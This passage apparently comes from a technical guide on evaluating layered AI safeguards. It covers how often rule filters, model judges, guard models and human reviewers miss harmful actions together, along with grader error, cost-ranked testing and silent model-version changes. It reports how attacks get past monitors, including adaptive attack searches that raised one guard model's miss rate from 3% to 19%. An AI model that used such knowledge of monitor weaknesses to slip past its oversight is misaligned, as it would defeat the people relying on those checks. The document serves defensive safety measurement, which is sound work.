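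Grading errors matter more as joint misses become rarer. When Alotaibi and Ahmed had the same automated grader judge identical responses again, its verdict on whether the attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. At a true joint miss rate of 1 in 1,000, a grader that wrongly reported joint misses 1% of the time would produce about ten false ones for each real one. A person can check every apparent joint miss, but this won't find real ones that the grader overlooked.

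The grader also declined to judge 240 of 8,003 responses, and a second grader counted 167 of those as successful attacks. Treating them as failed attacks would have lowered the measured success rate by 7 to 9 percentage points for each affected safeguard.

### Why rank the pairs at all

If every layer can run on the same test set, a single test measures all the pairs. It also measures how often R, I and O all miss and how often the whole system fails, so the developer can estimate the risk without Fréchet bounds. Running five layers on 1,000 inputs takes 5,000 runs, however many pairs are compared.

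This is a good objection, and a developer who can run such a test should do so instead of ranking pairs. The test needn't cost much when the layers are software. Yang used 642 calls, including repeat checks, to collect verdicts from three judges on 1,119 actions. The calls used about 26 million input tokens and 1.3 million output tokens, and most contained ten actions each. When Yang submitted a sample one action at a time, up to about one in ten miss labels changed, so batching made the test cheaper but less accurate.

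Ranking is still useful when some layers are hard to test. Human reviewers are slow and expensive. Account monitoring looks for patterns in a user's behaviour over days or weeks, so the developer has to test it with whole simulated accounts instead of single prompts. An outside vendor may charge for access or forbid large numbers of attack prompts. For rare harms, such as help with weapons, experts may have to write each realistic input by hand, and the developer may not be able to afford the 2,995 inputs needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000.

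In these cases, the developer can log the cheap layers first and rank the remaining tests by reduction per unit of cost.

Suppose J in the five-layer example is a human reviewer who costs $20 per harmful input, and O belongs to a vendor that charges a flat $1,000 for a test. The developer has already run R, I and L on 1,000 inputs. R and I missed 8 of them together, which puts route A's risk at no more than 0.0157 and the system risk between 0 and 0.116. The next tests compare as follows, if the misses turn out to be independent:

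| Next test | Cost | System risk afterwards | Reduction | Percentage points per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| J on L's 13 misses from 100 inputs | $260 | 0.0003–0.070 | 40% | 152 |
| J on all 130 of L's misses | $2,600 | 0.007–0.038 | 73% | 28 |
| O on the 8 joint misses of R and I | $1,000 | 0–0.104 | 10% | 10 |

The 13 reviews are by far the best value, and for $260 they could also show early that the system fails the 3% limit. If J missed 10 of the 13, the joint miss rate would be at least 4.9%.

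They can't show that the system is acceptable, though. Even with no joint misses in 100 inputs, the two-sided upper limit for L–J would be 3.6%. To show that the risk is below 0.03, the developer would need both the full set of reviews and the vendor's test, which together would put it between 0.007 and 0.026. Reduction per dollar is therefore a good guide to where to start, but the developer should check that the budget covers enough tests to determine whether the system is acceptable.

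Checking the results after 100 inputs and again after 1,000 increases the risk that random variation will produce a misleading result. The developer can keep the total chance of error within 5% by using 97.5% intervals at each check.

### Different inputs, different versions

A confidence interval allows for luck in drawing the test inputs. It doesn't allow for real attacks being different from the test set.

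Under the strict definition, none of the 129 harmful actions in the collection used to tune the filter got past both Yang's rule filter and GPT-5.5 judge. In the collection from a domain that the rules did not target, 7 of 87 (8%) got past both. The combined rate for all three collections, 10 of 560 (1.8%), mostly reflects how many actions each collection contributed.

A developer can report the joint miss rate for each type of input and weight these rates by the mix of attacks it expects. If the mix is unknown, the overall rate could be anywhere between the lowest and highest of these rates. Here, that means up to 8%, before allowing for sampling error.

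The choice of test inputs can also exclude difficult cases. For the collection with the 8% rate, an independent person relabelled 224 actions and disagreed with the original label on 31. Yang's test excluded those 31 actions, so its results provide little information about actions whose harmfulness is unclear.

Any measured failure rate can be too low if attackers adapt to the safeguards. One guard model let through 3% of attacks from Alotaibi and Ahmed's main search but 19% from a different search.

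The layers can change as well, sometimes without notice. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for one judge, but Claude Opus 4.8 answered 50 of the 112 batches. In 36 of those, only the model name recorded with each call showed the substitution. The older version judged 79% of the harmful actions in one collection and 32% in another, so comparing the collections also partly compared the two models.

The joint miss rate can change a lot between versions of a model. Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions under the lenient definition, 10 of them together with the rule filter. When Yang repeated the collection with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model missed 21, only one or two of them together with the filter. The older version also flagged 76 of 379 harmless actions, compared with 4 for Sonnet 5.

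The correlations changed less than the miss rates in the repeat collection. Phi under the strict definition was between −0.05 and 0.04 for pairs that included the rule filter and between 0.34 and 0.58 for pairs of judges, close to the original results. An old phi might therefore be a reasonable pinching target after an update, until new data arrive, but an old joint miss rate is not.

### Actions sent to a human

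The filter and the GPT-5.5 judge had 2 joint misses in 560 actions under the lenient definition and 10 under the strict one. In the 8 cases that count as misses only under the strict definition, at least one layer sent the action to a human and neither layer blocked it. If the human approves a share r of those 8, the joint miss rate of the whole arrangement is (2 + 8r)/560. This is 0.4% if the human stops all of them and 1.8% if the human approves all of them or nobody reviews them.

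The developer can also set r too low, since its value is unknown. A reviewer's average miss rate may be a poor estimate of r, because these actions have already got past or confused two layers. Yang had no data on human reviewers, so the study doesn't show which value is right.

Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referring an action to a reviewer counted as catching it. Each time, counting referrals favored the judge that deferred most often. For example, this judge caught 21 actions that the other three had missed if referrals count, but it blocked only 13 of them and referred the other 8. A developer should report both counts unless it has measured what reviewers do with the cases they receive.

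### Remeasuring, and fixing targets in advance

The developer should measure a pair again when either layer's model, prompt, rules or thresholds change. New kinds of attack and changes to human review are also good reasons. Recording the name of the model that answered each call helps catch silent updates. The name in a settings file is not enough, because it may refer to whatever version the vendor currently provides.

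Remeasuring can take little work if the developer keeps the earlier results. If only J has changed, the developer needs to check only the inputs that L missed, which would be 75 of the 560 in Yang's data under the lenient definition. Some of the inputs should be new each time, since developers tend to fix the failures they have already seen.

Before the data arrive, an assessor can write down the pinching targets, the inputs, the sample size, the risk limit, how escalations will be scored, and what each possible result would mean for the decision. Giving a dated copy to someone outside the project makes it harder to choose a favourable target later.

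Yang did something similar before testing the rule filter and the judges for independence. The main criterion was a factor of two in the odds. One pair had already fallen outside it in earlier data, but Yang kept the criterion and reported the failure.

Including a pair known to be dependent helps test whether a criterion for independence works. A second criterion required phi to be between −0.30 and 0.30. All four pairs with the rule filter met it, but so did the dependent pair, two judges for which the odds of one missing were 8.5 times as high when the other missed. Yang had stated in advance that such a result would disqualify the criterion, and so did not claim independence.

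A plan can still turn out to be wrong. Yang had planned to use only the most common version of each judge, but this would have left 279 of the 560 harmful actions. Yang used all the versions, reported the change and gave the results for each version separately. An assessor who has to depart from the plan can do the same and show the result under the original rule beside the new one.
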